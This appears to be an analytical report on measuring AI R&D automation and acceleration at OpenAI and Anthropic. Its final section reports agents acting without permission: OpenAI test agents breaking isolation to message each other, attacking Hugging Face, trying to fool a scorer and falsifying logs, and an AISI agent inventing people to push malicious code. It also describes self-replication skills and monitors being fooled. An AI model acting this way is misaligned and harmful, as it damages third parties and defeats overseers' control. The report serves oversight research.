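On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had set that goal in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI uses the term for a system that works under human direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

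The definition does not include a success rate or a limit on how much direction people may give. A system that finished one three-day task in ten, with an engineer correcting it every few hours, could qualify. In OpenAI's data from the six months before the announcement, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

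Most of the other evidence in the September post is about how much researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. Agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but before June they had run for less time than people worked.

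An agent-workday measures how long an agent ran, not how much it achieved, so three agent-workdays are not equivalent to three extra researchers. An agent could spend eight hours on a task a person would finish in one, or do a week's work in those eight hours.

OpenAI also reported more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. Its chip supply had grown a lot over that period, so agents may not be the main cause of the increase. Requests for help depend less on chip supply. Researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team stopped holding help sessions because attendance had fallen.

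### Success without human help

OpenAI's most informative figures are its estimates of how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. For the September post, an AI classifier read the agents' sessions, judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably favours tasks with verifiable results over tasks that depend on judgement.

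OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November, using a revised method and counting only tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October agents succeeded more often at the longer tasks than they had at the shorter ones in March. This is a large gain in seven months if the tasks were of the same kind throughout. But OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and the success rate varies greatly with the kind of work. The next table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

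| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and tests | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve trained models | 25% |

Suppose researchers delegated only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code, and the agents never improved. If monitoring rose from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would still rise from 36% to 52%. Researchers may also have delegated harder work as the models improved, in which case the figures would understate the improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) concludes that the comparison does not isolate changes in capability. OpenAI could separate changes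 in capability from changes in the mix of tasks by publishing the monthly success rate for each kind of work, or by giving each new model the same set of old tasks.

The estimated task lengths are also uncertain. Overestimating a three-hour task by a factor of two, an error well within the range METR saw in its transcript study, would put it in the four-to-eight-hour band. If the classifier tends to overestimate, agents are succeeding at shorter tasks than the table suggests.

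### Google's chart and the problem of comparison

Google published a similar chart in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that agents inside Google succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take people about nine minutes. Naam puts the equivalent figure for OpenAI at 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

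OpenAI's October figures support a similar number. If we take the middle of each band, agents succeeded 46% of the time at tasks of about 2.8 hours and 35% of the time at tasks twice as long. Doubling the length therefore cut the odds of success by a little over a third, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 in METR's tests. Extending that trend to shorter tasks gives 50% success at a little over two hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Both horizons are far shorter than benchmarks suggest for the same generation of models.

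The gap between nine and 16 minutes does not show that Google's agents are worse than OpenAI's, because each company used its own classifiers on its own tasks and Naam adjusted only OpenAI's figure. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing data as detailed as OpenAI's. Anthropic did report in June that Claude had succeeded at 76% of the hardest open-ended tasks in May, according to gentic.news, a machine-written summary. That is more than twice OpenAI's October rate for its longest tasks, but the two figures probably measure different things, because OpenAI's excludes every task in which a person stepped in and Anthropic may have counted such tasks as successes.

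### What researchers would give up

OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power.

These answers imply that agents raise productivity, since a team that would accept such a trade expects to do at least as well afterwards. If output depended only on the number of people, the 60% who remained would have to be about 1.7 times as productive with agents as without them. That is within the range of 1.4 to 2 that METR found when it asked technical workers about the value of their work. But with the one-third weight for labour used earlier, losing 40% of the people would cut research output by only about 16%, and losing 30% of the computing power would cut it by about 21%. Agents would then have to multiply output by only 1.2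 to 1.3 to make up for either loss.

The trade was hypothetical. METR made a similar objection to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which used staff estimates of how much AI sped them up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites the group's earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

### Where the ideas come from

OpenAI's November report also covers who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers credited people with every core idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the report, some researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports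 that one credited Codex with key insights, while another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

This may be the most important evidence in the report, because tests have found that agents are worst at the part of AI research that involves choosing and shaping ideas. It is also the weakest, because it consists of a few people's memories of long conversations. Researchers may not want to credit a tool with their best idea, while a company that sells the tool has an incentive to do so. Several researchers complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop", but one had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

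According to gentic.news, Anthropic has tried to measure models' research judgement by comparing the next step a researcher chose in a research session with the step a model would have chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a research direction, and the result depends on which sessions Anthropic picked. If researchers had gone wrong in many of them, a model could beat their choices without having better judgement in general.

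### From activity to progress

The November report includes measures of activity and a measure of results, which is OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. On that index, OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured across the field since late 2024. Meanwhile, the time that agents run for each researcher has risen elevenfold since May, to 5.7 agent-workdays a day.

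The small difference in progress is a good reason not to read an elevenfold rise in activity as anything close to an elevenfold rise in research. It doesn't prove that agents add little, because work they did in October may not affect a released model for months, and the two rates cover different periods.

According to OpenAI's September post, the company limited where its staff could run GPT-6 Astra in August, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models received about 85% of the lost capacity. A pause on one model may therefore slow research as a whole much less than it slows work on that model.

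### What outsiders want to know

In March 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, proposed a broader set of measures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, wanted to know whether automation speeds up dangerous capabilities more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee the work. Their 14 metrics fall into four groups, as astrangeattractor, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a post announcing the paper, explains:

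- **Experimental:** controlled tests of AI behaviour, such as whether oversight systems work.
- **Survey-based:** staff views on questions such as how much AI raises their productivity.
- **Operational:** records of research as it happens, such as how researchers divide their time.
- **Organisational:** facts about the company, such as how much of its research spending goes on capital rather than labour.

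Companies publish more from surveys than from any other group of measures. OpenAI asked a survey question about trades, and Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The other groups would be more informative, but companies have published only parts of them.

Capital share is the fraction of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than staff. If a company spends $9 on computing for every $1 it pays researchers, its capital share is 90%. A rising share could mean that AI is replacing people, but it could also mean only that the company is buying more chips. The measure would be most useful if it separated the computing power used to run agents from the computing power used to train models. OpenAI's daily spending figures are a step towards this, but they use list prices, which are probably higher than what the agents cost the company to run.

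Data on how researchers spend their time would show which work people still have to do. If they spent less time writing code and more reviewing agents' output, review would be the next bottleneck. OpenAI reports time by research area, and found that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September. These figures show which areas people work on, but not whether they spend their time writing code or checking it. OpenAI calls the tally a proxy because it does not cover all the time people worked.

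Anthropic reported that in one week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For AI-driven research, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on expert attention than on computing power. Data from a single week also can't show whether safety work is keeping pace.

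GovAI's researchers also want companies to count incidents in which AI systems subvert research or oversight. OpenAI has published reports on individual cases, including one in October about two internal agents that weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Without the number of agent sessions and the share that monitors cover, nobody can turn such reports into a rate. Anthropic gives a rate of one blocked decision in 47,000, but a blocked decision may be a harmless mistake, and its monitors may miss serious cases. Anthropic could estimate how many they miss by having people or agents deliberately attempt sabotage and reporting what share the monitors catch, the kind of experiment GovAI proposes.

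Anthropic adopted the scale from Epoch's task list, and OpenAI used the list's six groups to sort what agents do. OpenAI found that research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January and that every category had grown by August, but that high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what agents wrote. If both companies rated the same sixty tasks on the same scale, outsiders could compare the companies and see which tasks' ratings were rising.

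Some of these measures could reveal commercial secrets or security weaknesses, so GovAI's researchers suggest that companies share the most sensitive ones only with governments or outside auditors. Anthropic has said it will embed outside evaluators and give them access to internal data comparable to its own staff's. METR has already used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models are improving, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

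## METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

Company figures on code and delegated tasks don't show whether a company's models are improving faster than before, or whether AI is the reason. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, addressed both questions for Anthropic. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of AI. METR had seen internal data that almost no other outsider had seen, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

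### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their combined effort equalled that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free model access, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

METR published only a summary of what it could see, which thezvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). It covers:

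- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amount agents spent on them
- past gains in algorithms, and in how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips and data
- the computing power used for training in many areas
- headcount, and which staff contributed to which gains
- staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents
- about 15 interviews with key staff

The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR wanted. METR also depended on two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. METR believed these two knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. They could correct an outsider's mistakes, but they could also influence how METR understood the evidence, even unintentionally.

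### How to measure a change of pace

METR's main public evidence is a set of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from all the results at once. The expected score of a model with ability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

σ(α × (C − D))

σ is the same function as in METR's time-horizon curve, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. For example, suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, and α is 0.1 for both. A model with an ability of 150 would score 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one, and a model with an ability of 160 would score 88% and 50%. The fitting procedure estimates abilities from scores like these. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long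 as other models and benchmarks link them.

The units of the index are somewhat arbitrary. A ten-point gain multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor at any level of ability, but it does not necessarily add the same amount of usefulness each time. A different scale or set of benchmarks could therefore show a larger or smaller acceleration.

An analyst can estimate a change of pace by fitting one straight line to the scores over time up to a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. METR puts the break in October 2025. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier rate, the earlier rate was about 15 points a year.

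An error in the earlier slope affects the acceleration estimate as much as an error in the recent one. If Anthropic's true earlier rate had been 20 points a year, the recent rate of 29 points a year would be an acceleration of only 1.45 times. The estimate also depends on the date of the break, because each line is fitted to a fairly small number of models.

### The estimates

METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

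The unreleased models raised METR's estimate. The report calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training ended between July and October 2026. Anthropic had given lower figures in its system cards, with at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and later 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed the difference from the Haiku figure to the newer models in its data.

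METR also tried other statistical methods and left out some benchmarks and models. These variations gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, mostly close to two. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

Overall, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. This range is a judgement that also takes account of the redacted evidence, so nobody can derive it from the benchmark data alone. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening, most of those who worked on the project held this view, but significant disagreement remained.

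### How fast Anthropic would be going without AI

METR guessed that AI caused a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. The simplest reading of that figure divides up the extra speed. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would now be going 1.2 times as fast as before without it. The same calculation for METR's whole range gives:

| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without AI | How much AI multiplies the pace |
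|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 2.1 times |

These figures are an interpretation of METR's guess, and METR did not publish them. On this reading, AI alone has doubled Anthropic's pace only if the true acceleration is near the top of the range. The result also depends on the 80% figure. If AI caused only 55% of a doubling, it would multiply the pace by about 1.4.

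### Why METR credits AI

Before the evidence came in, there was good reason to doubt that Anthropic could speed up this much. METR notes that each improvement is harder to find than the last and that progress depends on growth in computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require an unusually large increase in some other input.

METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up in a way that explained the faster rise in scores. More computing power was the simplest explanation, but Anthropic had also been using more every year before October 2025. Steady growth in computing power would help keep scores rising at the old rate, and it could make them rise faster only if that growth sped up.

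80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR also considered other explanations, such as a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough. METR thought that these might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. A breakthrough usually raises scores once, so sustaining the higher rate of progress would take a continuing supply of breakthroughs or some input that keeps growing. Anthropic's automation index shows that AI assistance did keep growing.

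The timing partly supports this. The scores began to rise faster around October 2025, by which time Claude could write code by itself for hours. But the models released that autumn had been developed over the preceding months, when agents were weaker, so agents can't have contributed much to them. METR therefore thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in the faster rise in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

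In interviews, staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, though they saw early signs of Claude doing research on its own in several parts of the training process. One researcher described promising directions that Anthropic found only because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

This evidence fits METR's conclusion, but much of it could also have come from a company where agents had little effect on progress. METR's main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI are redacted.

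### Staff who feel 12 times as productive

In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive as working without AI. A few months earlier, the figure for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that. The estimates have risen quickly. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites a median of 2 times for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an average of 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview.

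METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains differ from the company's overall gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had already asked Anthropic to explain how it worded its earlier survey and how long people spent answering. Another reason for caution is that developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed.

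A twelvefold personal gain could still be compatible with a doubling of the company's pace. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the study or see the full version, worked out how the two might fit together in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026):

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to speed up by more than two times to double the overall pace. If each had contributed half of past progress, software would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to 2 to 3 because the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
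2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from experiments, which need compute. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the desired gain, which gives 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the gain in labour must keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's estimate is about 10 times.

The result is close to the polls, but Cotra's calculation assumes the doubling METR found, so the match shows only that the polls and the doubling are consistent. The result also depends on the weight given to labour. With the one-third weight used earlier in this report, step 2 would cube the gain instead of squaring it, giving a factor of 8 to 27 before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

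The result also depends on how much staff exaggerate. Developers in METR's trial overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would cut a 12-fold speedup to about 8-fold, still roughly what Cotra's calculation requires. But the developers also overestimated the share of time saved by about 40 percentage points, and correcting for that would leave a speedup of only about twofold. With equal weights, a twofold gain in labour speeds up software progress by about 1.4 times, too little to explain most of a doubling.

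### No bottleneck in sight

METR examined whether a lack of new ideas for algorithms, computing power for training or experiments, or data might stop progress in the following 12 months. It found no evidence of a significant limit and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

METR was not confident in this finding, because its view of the possible limits changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Bottlenecks are also hard to see in advance. For example, a shortage of compute for experiments may become obvious only once agents produce more good ideas than the company can test. The staff METR interviewed would probably have noticed a limit that was already slowing them down, but not necessarily the next one. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how close any of them might be to slowing the work.

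### One jump or a steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the benchmark scores show an acceleration of only about 1.4 times. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the old rate was 15 points a year, 1.4 times that is about 21, and a single jump of 8 points would account for roughly the rest of the year's 29-point gain.

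Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised the same possibility before METR's study, suggesting that Mythos Preview might have used more compute than the trend for Anthropic's models would predict, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. This can be true even if METR is right about compute, because a company's total training compute can grow steadily while it uses a large share on one unusually big model.

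METR rejected the idea that there was only a jump at Mythos, and the unreleased models make that idea harder to defend because they continued to improve afterwards. But the scores also fit a jump followed by a steeper slope. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and a change in slope, the slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the earlier one. That is an amateur analysis with charts drawn by Claude, and it includes very few models after the jump.

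Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR's main reasons for its conclusion were in the material Anthropic had redacted, and that the scores were only the part left public. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is relevant to whether METR is right, but people who haven't seen the evidence can't examine it.

Future scores will help settle this. Anthropic's models should gain about 21 points over the next year or so if there was a jump, and 29 or more if METR is right. A second large increase in model size would confuse the comparison again.

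### Whether Anthropic was catching up

METR acknowledged that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like an acceleration. The lower estimate of 1.4 times, which uses all developers' models, also suggests this. METR said this estimate may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because its models were less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

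A pseudonymous writer makes a more specific version of the objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. Epoch's index for the whole field began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. The writer points out that this acceleration happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when they also began improving about twice as fast. AI agents can't have caused the earlier acceleration, so it would be odd if they had caused such a similar one at Anthropic. The writer suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

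OpenAI's acceleration also lasted, which weakens one of METR's arguments, that a breakthrough was unlikely to explain a lasting acceleration. Epoch's index has grown at a roughly constant 14 points a year since late 2024, and agents were too weak to have caused the change. A new training method can evidently raise the rate of progress for a long time, perhaps because companies can keep applying it to more kinds of tasks and with more computing power.

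Epoch's steady line is weaker evidence against METR's result than it first appears. It covers only public models, and Anthropic's best models are internal. It also follows only the leading company, so it doesn't show when a company that is behind speeds up. If Anthropic stays ahead and its released models keep improving at twice its old rate, Epoch's line should eventually become steeper too. According to 80,000 Hours, the economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to test whether Anthropic had only been catching up, expecting to undermine METR's result, but came away convinced by it.

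Catching up and AI assistance could both have contributed to the acceleration. A late gain from reinforcement learning would fit METR's view that other causes mattered in 2025, and agents could have become the main cause in 2026. In that case, the 80% is the least certain of METR's published figures, because it depends on how quickly that shift happened.

### Tasks that are easy to score

AECI consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR was unsure whether the progress of Anthropic's models had sped up as much on broader, less clearly defined work, and its later tests in November found models still worse than people at tasks that need judgement. Agents help most with the kind of work that benchmarks measure. Anthropic may also train more directly for its own benchmarks than for others, which would inflate AECI compared with Epoch's independent tests.

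The index can also understate progress. METR noted that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. For example, growth in mathematics benchmark scores has not sped up much, although AI has begun to solve problems that had gone unsolved for decades. METR also thought it might be underestimating the acceleration if it had given too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

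### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had done this and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. METR could also freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

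Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together, so other experts might have read the same data differently. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his view, publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go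 faster", which would increase the danger METR is worried about. He added that Anthropic was still weighing the decision, and promised a report with its own analysis in the following weeks.

McCandlish's argument is reasonable for details of training methods, which rivals could copy. It is weaker for evidence about how much AI contributed, some of which Anthropic could probably publish as ranges or rough categories. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had commercial reasons to control what people learned about its progress.

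METR's access revealed a difference between the company's public and private statements. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two. It considered this more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

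Someone other than METR could check the full report without Anthropic publishing it. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi wants Congress to demand the unredacted version. A second evaluator working under the same secrecy rules could read it and say whether the evidence supports the 80% figure.

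## Self-replication tests and agents acting without permission

The tests most directly related to loss of control measure whether an agent can copy itself and keep running. Since ARC tested GPT-4 for this ability in 2023, evaluators have split the task into parts and scored each one, so that scores start to rise before any agent can complete the whole task. In 2026, they also got evidence from real events when agents in cybersecurity tests attacked organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

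### The parts of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI system would need to spread across the internet. The tests cover getting a model's weights, obtaining money and computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping access to those machines. In one task, the agent has to buy computing power from a cloud provider, and in another it has to pass the identity checks that financial services require.

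The institute published results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still thought these models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. Its tests are simplified, and a real escape would require an agent to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. The models were also best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves and keep their access.

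An average score doesn't show this unevenness. Suppose an escape had four stages. An agent that succeeded at each one 60% of the time would complete all four about 13% of the time. An agent that succeeded 90% of the time at the first two stages and 30% of the time at the last two would have the same average, but would complete all four only about 7% of the time. A 7% chance is reassuring if a failed attempt alerts somebody. If it doesn't, the agent would have about an even chance of escaping within ten attempts.

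Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested several of these steps together by telling agents to break into other computers and copy themselves there. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in about a year. Live in the Future points out how much the set-up favoured the agents. Every target had chips that could run a model and software with a weakness that a competent administrator would have fixed. Nobody reviewed the agents' commands, and no system watched for intruders.

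Palisade also released a simulator in which an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours. For that to happen, the number of copies would have to double about every 53 minutes, the agents could not run out of vulnerable machines, and nobody could shut them down. Palisade calls the figure an upper bound, not a forecast.

### Hour-long software tasks

The institute's tests of autonomy show a similar rise. In late 2023 the best models succeeded in under 5% of attempts at software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they succeeded in more than 40%. In cybersecurity, the length of task that models could complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour in mid-2025, doubling at least every eight months or so.

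These results fit METR's original seven-month trend, but they are not a fully independent check, because the institute used METR's method for the cybersecurity estimate and relied on experts' guesses of how long the tasks take people. The institute also found that, in late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised success on a software benchmark by almost 40% compared with a basic scaffold. A model can therefore become more capable after its release without further training.

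Scores on self-replication tests and on long software tasks rose over the same two years. We would expect this if general skill at long tasks carries over to the skills needed for escape, but almost every AI score rose in that period.

### Inside four companies

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using agents internally in February and March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. METR asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

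METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. To judge ability, it used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's systems. To judge motive, it collected incidents from companies' public documents, their private reports and its own tests. It rated each incident for how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much the agent had tried to hide this. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour.

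It found that the motive was to complete a hard task, or to appear to have done so. An agent might start an unauthorised copy of itself to get more computing power for its assigned job, rather than to escape.

METR judged that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. A small one might therefore last until somebody had a reason to investigate. METR expected more robust deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months".

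Confidence in early 2026 came partly from the fact that models had to reason in written language to solve hard problems, so monitors could read their plans. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. This protection would weaken if models learned to plan without writing much down, which the UK institute considers possible.

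### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months later, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, which they reconstruct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but some agents with impossible tasks found a way to exchange messages.

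| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI starts the tests |
| 8 | Agents begin to leave one another messages |
| 9 | One agent starts assigning work to hundreds of others, mostly on ways to fool the scorer |
| 10 | An agent finds working passwords for Hugging Face accounts |
| 11 | Hundreds of agents join the attack and get into Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | Many agents stop at the same moment, including the main coordinators, for unknown reasons |
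| 13 | Hugging Face locks out the rest |

About 1,200 agents took part in the exchange and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack lasted about three days, but OpenAI says its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. Similar activity had already caused an outage on 4 July, after which OpenAI investigated and wiped the agents' messages. The agents were communicating again within about a day of the restart, and the last messages OpenAI recovered are from 19 July.

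### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without completing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they searched Hugging Face's private data for clues about the scorer.

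OpenAI was not running any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Their mistake fits the finding in METR's May report that agents were weak at modelling adversaries. It also shows that an agent can do harm even when it misunderstands its situation.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent refused, and another carried on but avoided deleting anything or restarting machines.

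Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the group. Others pressed them to keep their promises to do so. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsified entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

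The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. Three people could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI chose the period they studied, and they could not test how the main model would behave in other situations because they had no access to it.

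### An incident at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that staff ran 122 times on simulated networks with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. They have found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

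Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates overstate how often agents started acting this way on their own, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

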